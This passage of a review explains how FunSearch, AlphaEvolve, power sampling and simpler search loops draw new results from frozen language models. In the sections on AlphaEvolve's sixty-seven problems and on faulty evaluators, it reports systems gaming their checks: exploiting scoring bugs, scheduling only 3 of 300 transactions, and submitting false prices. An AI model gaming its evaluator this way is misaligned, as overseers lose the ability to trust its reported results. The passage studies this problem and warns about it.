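Later work supports the general finding but not every figure. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, reran the original method. On all three models, it again beat low-temperature sampling on mathematics but scored slightly lower on GPQA. Zhou and colleagues improved the method by rewriting from points where the model had just become less certain of the next token, which often mark a choice between approaches. This version beat low-temperature sampling on GPQA for all three models, but by no more than one point.

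Much of the delay turned out to be avoidable. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting it more than tenfold, and *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops many partial answers in parallel, reports a speed-up of up to 17.6 times.

It is less clear that any of these methods produces the target distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of computation, the methods mostly keep the text to which the model assigns the highest probability. In one run of the parallel method, the 64 final answers shared only six distinct beginnings. A simpler procedure that regularly kept and copied the most likely partial answers achieved most of the same gains. Talwar and colleagues also trained a model to match the target distribution more closely, but it did not consistently improve on low-temperature sampling.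 These results undermine Karan and Du's explanation of why power sampling works, but not the evidence for latent capability, since the simpler procedure also used only the model's own probabilities.

A more basic problem is that the most likely single solution may be wrong. Suppose a model has three ways of reaching the correct answer, each with probability 0.20, and one way of reaching a wrong answer, with probability 0.35. Ordinary sampling gives the correct answer 60 per cent of the time. With α = 4, the three correct solutions have a combined weight of 3 × 0.20⁴ = 0.0048, against 0.35⁴ = 0.0150 for the wrong one, so the model gives the wrong answer about three times in four.

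Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, compared majority votes over eight answers drawn with ordinary sampling and with power sampling. Power sampling lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. In a setting they studied closely, it made correct answers more likely overall but strengthened the leading wrong answer even more. Power sampling tends to reinforce confident mistakes that an outside evaluator could reject.

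Power sampling also leaves most hard problems unsolved. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which took place after all five had been released. Their improved method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 2.0 to 9.4 per cent, and the best of the five reached 13.1 per cent. None of the models has more than about eight billion weights, so these experiments don't show how much capability remains latent in the largest models.

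## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found new results

A search loop lets later attempts build on earlier ones, which independent sampling does not. Two search loops from Google DeepMind, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), are the main evidence for the view that frozen-weight methods can create new capability, because both found mathematical objects better than any previously published.

### How FunSearch works

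FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. No three different points in it can add up to zero in every coordinate, where 3 and 6 also count as zero. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break this rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. Checking a candidate is easy, but the eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰.

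FunSearch does not ask the model for a list of points. A person first writes a skeleton, an ordinary program that builds a cap set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that doesn't break the rule. The skeleton lacks only the function that assigns priorities, and the model writes that part. The first version of the function gives every point the same priority. The loop then repeats four steps:

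1. The software takes two earlier priority functions from its database and puts them in a prompt, labelled version 0 and version 1, with the better one second. The prompt ends with the first line of an unwritten version 2.
2. The model continues the text and so writes version 2.
3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or return something that isn't a cap set.
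4. The software stores the surviving function with its score, ready for later prompts.

A loop that always used its two best programs could get stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. FunSearch therefore divides its database into islands, separate populations that all start from the same program. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island.

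Within an island, the software groups programs with identical scores and picks group i with probability proportional to e^(sᵢ ÷ T), where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, a group is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one scoring a point lower, and at T = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely. T falls as programs accumulate, which concentrates the search on the best ones, and then jumps back up, which makes the choices more varied again. Within a group, the software is more likely to pick shorter programs.

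FunSearch used Codey, a Google model trained on a large amount of code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the model "frozen" and did not fine-tune it on any of their problems. They generated on the order of a million programs to get their results. They chose a fast model over a slower, better one, and found that the exact choice mattered little as long as the model was trained on enough code.

### Cap sets and bin packing

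The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Only four of 140 runs succeeded, so this was difficult even for the whole system.

FunSearch also improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension. When n is large, the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, where C is called the capacity. Mathematicians had proved that C is between 2.2180 and 2.756. To raise the lower bound, FunSearch searched for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Its first improvement raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search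 space far smaller, and FunSearch raised the bound to 2.2202.

The small difference between the bases compounds, so 2.2202ⁿ is about 2.7 times as large as 2.2180ⁿ when n is 1,000. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the improvement as the largest in 20 years. Most of the improvement came after people had spotted the symmetry, so they deserve part of the credit.

The third problem, online bin packing, is practical. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity without knowing what comes next, using as few bins as possible. A common rule called best fit chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved rules that use the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 33 units free and another has 70. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves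 a gap of 3 units that may never be filled, whereas an evolved rule might choose the second and leave a useful 40.

On a standard set of bin-packing problems with many items, the best-fit rule used 4.94 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the rule FunSearch evolved used 2.47 per cent more. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more and the evolved rule used 0.03 per cent more. Every FunSearch run on bin packing beat the usual rules, and every run on admissible sets beat the old capacity bound.

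### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept the basic cycle and enlarged nearly every part of it. The table summarises their own comparison.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One function of up to 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
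| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | No benefit | Better results |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background |

AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model that supplied most of the ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, a stronger model that occasionally supplied better ones. Their weights stayed frozen too. Novikov and colleagues contrast AlphaEvolve with a system that fine-tunes its model during the search, and they mention training future models on AlphaEvolve's results as a possible next step.

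For many problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for an answer rather than construct one directly. Each program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow, compute-intensive call to the model can then start a search that checks millions of candidates using little compute. Early programs tend to specialise in making large improvements to crude starting points, and later ones in polishing good solutions. This makes it harder to credit the results to the model, since ordinary computation does most of the searching.

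### Multiplying matrices and packing spheres

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

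AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications instead of 49. It works for complex numbers, which have a real part and a multiple of the square root of −1. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because they can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks and each block can be split again. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of splitting reduce the number of multiplications by about 12 per cent.

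The model found the 48 steps by editing a standard numerical optimiser rather than writing them out itself. The optimiser starts from random numbers and adjusts them until they describe a valid multiplication method. Over 15 edits, the model added random noise and penalties for numbers far from a whole or half number, and made other changes that helped the optimiser find shorter methods. The evaluator rounded the numbers to whole or half values and checked that the result was exactly correct. In the same way, AlphaEvolve improved the best known step counts for 14 matrix sizes and matched the record for others, including 3×3.

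The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, it is 6. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Mathematicians have proved that the true number is at most 868.

### Savings inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each job. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processing capacity is still free, and that capacity is then wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that gives each available machine the score

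−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A machine on which the job would use half of each scores −3. One on which it would use a fifth of the processing capacity and four fifths of the memory scores −5.25, so the rule avoids it. After Google adopted the rule across its data centres, it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources that would otherwise have gone unused.

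Another evolved rule was used to decide how to split up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. It made this operation 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, which also affects how restrictive a training cap would be. Novikov and colleagues report that other design software independently found one of AlphaEvolve's changes, a simplification of a chip circuit.

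As in circle packing, the evaluator supplied information that was very unlikely to be in the weights, here from simulations of Google's workloads and from timings on its chips. The scheduling rule is a one-line formula that a language model can easily write, but it was hard to know which formula to keep.

### Removing parts of the loop

Novikov and colleagues tested what components of AlphaEvolve contribute by running it without them (an ablation). They used matrix multiplication and kissing number problems, with three runs per version. The most relevant version, "no evolution", gives the model the same starting program every time, so it is independent sampling with an evaluator. It did worse than the full system on the same computing budget.

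Removing the background information from the prompt also lowered the scores on both tasks. Scores on matrix multiplication fell too when the system used only a small model, when the model could edit only one function, or when it could no longer improve its own instructions. The loop, the weights and the information supplied by people therefore all contributed.

The comparison with independent sampling supports the creation view, but its results are averages across many targets. It doesn't show whether independent attempts could have found the 48-step method, or how many it would have taken. The search loop's advantage may not hold on every problem, since Beck and colleagues found one on which a search loop did no better than independent attempts.

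FunSearch's results are less informative on this point. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that showing the model two earlier programs worked better than showing it one, and that showing it more than two added little. They also found that a skeleton usually helped a great deal.

### Sixty-seven problems

The fullest record of where AlphaEvolve works is the study by Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the study's 67 problems and matched it for 36, leaving eight where it fell short. Some of the problems had already been solved, so matching the known answer was the best possible outcome for those.

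The 36 matches are weaker evidence than the 23 improvements, because the known results might have been in the model's training data. In one case, AlphaEvolve produced a four-dimensional construction very close to a published one. Nobody had given it the paper, but Gemini might have been trained on it. The model couldn't have recalled an improvement from training, although it could have recalled the ideas behind it.

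Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. For an autocorrelation inequality, a problem about functions and shifted copies of themselves, the team ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with a stronger model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but it could beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it could not find the stronger model's most elaborate constructions.

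Hints often made a large difference, and two cases support different conclusions. The first concerned Nikodym sets, which are sets of points on a finite grid that contain nearly complete lines through every point of the grid. The goal is to leave out as many points as possible. On a grid of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first left out a number proportional to q log q. The team then told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, but not how to build one. It immediately did much better and eventually reached that size. For q = 10,201, q^1.5 is about a million, while q log q is about 94,000. AlphaEvolve evidently could already find such sets without being given a method, which looks like elicitation.

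The second case concerned difference bases. The numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6 form a difference basis for 1 to 6, because each number from 1 to 6 is the difference between two of them. The aim is to minimize the square of the number of elements divided by the length of the range. In this example, that ratio is 4² ÷ 6, or about 2.67. The record was 2.6571, and AlphaEvolve could not beat it unaided. After the team gave it code for a known algebraic construction, it reached 2.6390. In this case, people supplied the key method and AlphaEvolve found a better way to use it.

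Errors in the evaluator could also mislead the search. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve kept finding irregular functions that exploited errors in the scoring program and received impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues call this cheating and advise designing the evaluator carefully. A record is trustworthy only if the check behind it is sound, though for most of these problems a separate program can verify the final object.

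Some discoveries were more than numerical improvements. For one family of grids, AlphaEvolve wrote a general construction. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved it correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned that proof into a computer-checked one. Quanta Magazine describes a later project in which five mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for pairs of card shuffles with a complicated structure between them. It returned about 50 lines of code. One of the mathematicians noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two, and the group then worked out that the structures were enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked for.

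### Objections and replies

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was impressed that AlphaEvolve worked on so many problems and needed so few model outputs, but in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) he doubted that its results were very important. He objected, for example, that the 48-step method uses complex numbers even when both matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications, more than Strassen's 49.

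Dumas and Pernet (2025) solved this problem within weeks in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only fractions and still takes 48 multiplications.

Another complaint is that older methods already needed fewer than 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but those methods cannot be used on blocks within blocks because they typically rely on a × b being equal to b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. An earlier DeepMind system had also found a method with 47 multiplications for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The record of 48 therefore applies to methods that work on blocks and in ordinary arithmetic. Davis points out that using the 48-multiplication method repeatedly gives a running time that grows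 like n^2.792, while the best theoretical methods grow like n^2.37, although those are too cumbersome for practical use.

Davis was also unsure that one more sphere in 11 dimensions would excite mathematicians. The earlier record of 592 came from a general study of symmetry, which Davis thought more likely to lead to further mathematics. This is a fair criticism of the result's importance, but it matters less for the dispute over elicitation, because the model may have been unable to produce even an unexciting record alone.

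Davis's request for more information matters more to that dispute. The original announcement described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set records, and left out how much human effort and computing they took. Georgiev and colleagues later reported all 67 of their problems, including the failures, and found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem directed it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) adds that experts spent many months refining how they posed problems to AlphaEvolve, so the few hours of preparation per problem understate the human contribution.

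Georgiev and colleagues, who used AlphaEvolve to find new results, conclude that it excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, told Quanta that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two for each.

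That fits the elicitation view quite well, because the standard ideas were probably in the weights, but it doesn't show whether the model could have combined them without the loop.

### The records in late 2026

Other people and systems have already beaten several of these records. The table tracks four of AlphaEvolve's results. The autocorrelation figure measures how closely a function's overlap with a shifted mirror image of itself can resemble a rectangular block, and higher is better.

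| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Multiplications for 4×4 matrices | 49 | 48, with complex numbers | 48, with fractions |
| Autocorrelation bound | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.961 |
| Sum of radii of 26 circles in a square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 2.63598 |

AI agents working together on the EinsteinArena platform found the arrangement of 604 spheres, according to *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026). For 4×4 matrices, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduced rounding errors but still used 48 multiplications. On the autocorrelation problem, two other researchers first beat AlphaEvolve by reaching 0.9016 with a standard optimisation technique. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it found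 the same kind of technique and reached 0.961. Beck and colleagues reached the circle-packing figure with a small open model.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source loop that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so AlphaEvolve's performance doesn't depend on anything secret at Google either. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company account of the system's first year, lists uses outside mathematics, including a 30 per cent reduction in one type of DNA-sequencing error. This answers Davis's remark that there was no evidence of usefulness in other sciences.

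The best of these results were clearly new to the world, but that does not settle whether the models could have produced them by answering directly. Even for the whole system, whether a result counts as within reach depends on how many runs are allowed. Four of FunSearch's 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, and at that rate it would need about 80 runs for a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

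## Which part of a search loop the gains come from

The records that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve set do not show how much the model, the evaluator, the human set-up, the loop and the budget each contributed. In 2026, several researchers tried to find out by changing one part and keeping the rest the same.

### Why saving partial progress can help

Suppose a good program needs ten separate improvements, and each one turns up in 1 attempt out of 100. A single answer contains all ten with probability (1/100)¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If an evaluator scores every attempt and a loop keeps any program that has gained the next improvement, the loop needs about 100 model calls per improvement, or about 1,000 in total. If it can collect the improvements in any order, it needs only about 300.

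A thousand independent attempts would have a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of producing the complete program. The best of them would usually contain just two of the ten improvements.

The calculation generously assumes that each improvement raises the score by itself, that later edits don't undo it, and that the chance of finding the next improvement stays at 1 in 100 as the program grows. If the evaluator gives credit only when all ten improvements are present, a program with nine scores the same as a program with none. The loop then has no partial progress to save, so every call has the same 1 in 10²⁰ chance as an independent attempt. In an intermediate case, the score rises only when improvements arrive in pairs. Each pair turns up once in 10,000 attempts, so the loop needs about 50,000 calls to find all five.

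The advantage also shrinks when the steps are easy or few. If the program needed ten improvements and each turned up in half of all attempts, independent sampling would take about 1,024 tries to produce the complete program, while the loop would take about 20 calls. If a solution depends on one rare idea, a loop has no advantage. Loops should therefore help most when a long series of small, measurable improvements leads to a good answer.

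### Leaving the band of likely answers

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give another reason why a loop might beat independent sampling. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, they argue that ordinary samples stay in a narrow band of probability, and that combining parts of different samples can produce answers outside it.

A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time shows why such a band exists. The most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but it almost never happens. More than 99 per cent of the time, the coin lands heads between 870 and 930 times. Similarly, under the assumptions that Xu and colleagues make, nearly every long answer to a given prompt has a log-probability per token close to the average.

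Suppose a model sometimes solves a problem with algebra and sometimes with geometry, but rarely switches halfway. Joining the first half of an algebraic solution to the second half of a geometric one can produce a text outside the band. Each half is ordinary, but the model gives the combined text a tiny probability because the second half does not follow from the first.

A recombined candidate may also be nonsense, since its second half could refer to a triangle that its first half never introduced. Random gibberish lies outside the band too. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that recombination makes unusual candidates available. Their method relies on a separate scoring step to find the few useful ones.

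The mathematical support is limited, and Xu and colleagues call it an intuition, not a formal theory. The argument assumes that each token carries at least ρ nats of information about the next, and that the model's uncertainty about the next token never exceeds κ nats. The proof guarantees a chance of escape only if the number of joins times ρ exceeds the number of tokens times κ. If ρ were 1 and κ were 0.5, a 1,000-token answer would need over 500 joins. The idea is still plausible, because a single join between two very different solutions could lower the probability by much more than the guaranteed minimum.

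When the answers are programs, Xu and colleagues ask the model to merge two of them, because cutting and joining code directly would usually break it. The merged program is still an ordinary sample from the model, but the prompt now contains the two earlier programs, as FunSearch's prompts do. A program that is extremely unlikely given the original request can become quite likely given a later prompt, with the same weights.

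Xu and colleagues added their method to ShinkaEvolve, an open-source search loop similar to AlphaEvolve, and ran it with GPT-5 on the 26-circle problem. The average sum of radii over three runs rose from 2.478 to 2.623 on the same budget. They also tested the method's parts separately on logic puzzles, training a small model on the answers the search found. Removing recombination reduced the gains, while removing the scores for partial solutions left performance close to or below that of ordinary training without the search. Recombination was therefore of little use without those scores, as we would expect from the ten-improvement example.

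### Nine problems on a $20 budget

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One was independent sampling. The other, which they call sequential conditioned sampling, generates 20 programs per round. After the first round, it shows the model three programs from the previous round with their scores. These are chosen at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of how well they scored. After ten rounds, the method starts from scratch.

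Every method used Gemini 2.5 models with a $20 budget per problem and the same prompt, which contained little expert advice. The table also lists AlphaEvolve's results, which probably took a larger budget and more expert knowledge.

| Problem | Better score | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
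| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
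| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These results are weak evidence about any single problem, because cost limited Gideoni and colleagues to one ShinkaEvolve run on each.

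The results for the uncertainty inequality and the 16 points are the best evidence here for the elicitation view. On both problems, independent sampling beat the records from before AlphaEvolve (0.3523 and 12.890) without needing a search loop. Such improvements were new in 2025, and the models could not have copied AlphaEvolve's answers because their training data ended in January 2025, months before its results came out.

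Results on the Heilbronn problem support the other side. The task is to place 11 points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Sequential sampling scored 9 per cent higher than independent sampling and matched AlphaEvolve, while independent sampling did not reach even the old record of 0.036. Seeing earlier attempts evidently helped, although sequential sampling did not pick out the best ones.

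Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern outside mathematics. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems when every method could test 50 programs. Sequential sampling matched or beat a specialised search loop in six of ten machine-learning competitions, each with a 24-hour limit. The researchers had to add a debugging step for the competitions because programs written in one go almost never ran.

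### What people put into the problem

The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. It limits how close to zero the points can be beyond which the two are never negative. A search program looks for a function that gets as close to that limit as possible. AlphaEvolve's version built the function from four terms of a known formula, so the search could only adjust the sizes of those terms.

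Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow eight terms and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve then all improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. This gain came from the human change rather than the choice of search method, and it was about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's original improvement from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

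They also made some problems harder on purpose. When they limited every circle in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods reached the same sum, 2.514. Each formulation seems to have a ceiling that different search methods can reach with enough budget, though the table shows that $20 was not always enough.

Advice in the prompt can help one method and hurt another. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which suggests approaches to the problem, and in one of three runs with a plainer prompt. The same advice lowered the result of independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and that of sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect the prompt was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes.

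In an earlier version of the study, independent sampling had access to a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of circle centres. With this function, a thousand attempts found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve. The failure of gpt-oss-20b's 12,800 independent attempts therefore doesn't show that independent sampling in general can't find the packing.

Beck and colleagues found that starting code can help or mislead. Their loop did much worse without it on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which asks how small the largest overlap between a function and shifted copies of its complement can be. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, the starting code was probably a handicap, because it searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can include numbers in the millions. All the methods they tried with this code stalled at about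 95 per cent of AlphaEvolve's score. They then switched to gpt-oss-20b, removed the code and described the rough size and sparseness of the known solution. The score rose to 99 per cent, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the hint and how much from the new model.

### Counting tokens instead of attempts

Comparisons that give each method the same number of attempts favour loops, because an attempt within a loop uses more tokens than an independent one. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 recorded runs of three search loops with GPT-5 mini. An attempt within a loop used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent attempt used about 4,000 to 6,000. Loop attempts use more because their prompts contain the current program and some of its predecessors, which get longer as the search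 goes on, while an independent attempt needs only the task description.

Oved and colleagues therefore gave independent sampling as many tokens as the loops, which allowed it about six times as many attempts as the loops made. The five tasks were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem, planning cheap data transfers between cloud computers (Cloudcast), scheduling database transactions, and scheduling requests to language models (PRISM). They ran each of the 15 combinations of a loop and a task 40 times.

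The table shows how much the loops' best scores exceeded those of independent sampling. Each range covers the three loops. The last column comes from smaller follow-up experiments with other models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, equal attempts | GPT-5 mini, equal tokens | Another model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
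| Cloudcast | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% | 6 to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, the margin was 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues explain that this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps improving the result. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as an edit.

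The Gemini results suggest that how much a loop helps depends on the model as well as the task. On Cloudcast, a loop hardly helped GPT-5 mini but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a lot. Across the nine Gemini combinations, the loops were 30 per cent ahead on average, even at equal tokens. The difference on Cloudcast may be because GPT-5 mini could already write a nearly optimal program in one go, while Gemini needed several steps.

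Oved and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison also favours independent sampling by stopping early. They had up to 8,000 independent programs per task and stopped each comparison when those ran out, after 28 to 48 million tokens, only about a fifth of what the loops had used. The loops' scores were still rising at that point, while independent sampling had mostly levelled off. The last doubling of independent attempts improved the circle-packing score by 0.00 per cent and the Heilbronn score by 1.37 per cent. The margins in the table are therefore lower bounds on what longer runs would show.

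A small margin can also matter when the aim is to set a record. AlphaEvolve's first circle-packing record beat the previous one by only 0.07 per cent, so a lead of 1 to 4 per cent is substantial on that problem.

### Simple loops and elaborate ones

Even if feeding results back sometimes helps, it is unclear how much of the rest of the search loop is necessary. Beck and colleagues used a loop that keeps only one program. On the minimum-overlap problem, it reached 0.380898, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. They then tried adding separate populations, several good programs in one prompt, deliberately dissimilar programs and the printed output of earlier code. None gave a significant improvement, and most made the results worse.

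In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion. Smith built a loop that led a model, GLM-4.7, through the scientific method. The model had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. The loop wrote a program for finding the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The program averaged 0.842 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.803 for a standard tool.

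To find out why the loop worked, Smith compared ten versions of it with one-shot attempts from the same model and prompt, following an analysis plan fixed in advance. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the one-shot attempts. The full scientific-method version did worse than the one-shot attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. On separate genomic data, the best program from any loop and the best one-shot program scored within 0.002 of each other.

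Smith concludes that such agents do not reason beyond what training put in the weights, and that automated research is sampling, selection and remixing. This is close to a pure elicitation view. However, the version that did best overall gave the model its last attempt along with the problem and the required interface, so it still used some feedback. Both sides of the comparison also used an evaluator to select the best attempts. The experiment is strong evidence against the value of the elaborate instructions, but weaker evidence against the value of feedback. It also covers only one task and one main model.

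*CodeEvolve*, by contrast, suggests that the full search loop contributes to the gains. It used an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to compare the full loop with a simpler loop and with repeated prompting from the original program. The full loop produced the best result on every problem. For packing 32 circles, only the full loop beat AlphaEvolve. For 26 circles, the simpler loop needed more than twice as many attempts to match the full loop.

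These comparisons measured budgets in attempts, so by the standard of Oved and colleagues they probably gave repeated prompting too small a budget. This concern is weaker for Beck and colleagues, because their unconnected attempts also had a program in the prompt, which probably made the difference in cost per attempt smaller.

### When the evaluator is wrong

A search loop optimizes its evaluator's score, even when that score is wrong. In the transaction-scheduling task, the loop's highest-scoring program appeared to be five times as good as the best independent attempt. Oved and colleagues reran it and found that it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator had rewarded the short schedule without checking that it was complete. Once they required every transaction to be present, the loop's lead fell to 2 per cent.

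Selection can fill a loop with programs that exploit the evaluator. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same trick, and over a third of all candidates received the same inflated score. Independent sampling may also find a trick, but later attempts don't copy it. The evaluators for the other two computing tasks had similar gaps. A program could submit false prices for its data transfers on Cloudcast, or score well on PRISM after answering just 2 per cent of requests. Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem had sound checks, and the audit found no exploits there, so the Heilbronn result doesn't depend on one.

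Random variation in scores can also mislead a search. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. They scored each scaffold three times on one year's exam, kept the best and tested it on the next year's. Accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a plain majority vote, which then outscored every automatically designed scaffold. When they scored the chosen scaffolds ten times, even the results on the original exam were lower than first reported, because the search had partly selected scaffolds that scored well by chance.

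Smith's project shows the opposite problem, an evaluator that gives too little useful information. Its first evaluator used artificial data that corresponded poorly to real DNA, and a fault deleted the detailed results before the model could read them. Eventually 49 runs in a row brought no accepted improvement. Smith switched to real data, restored the detailed results and rewrote the instructions, and the search began to progress quickly. Because Smith made these changes together, the progress can't all be attributed to the evaluator, but Smith thinks the detailed results may have helped most.

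### The same loop with a different model

In *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search*, Ono Filho (2026) kept a small FunSearch-style loop fixed and changed the model. The main test problem, beat-the-average, is to design a probability distribution that maximizes the chance that three numbers drawn from it add up to less than twice a fourth. The best known construction gives a chance of about 0.4007, and AlphaEvolve's published result is 0.3890.

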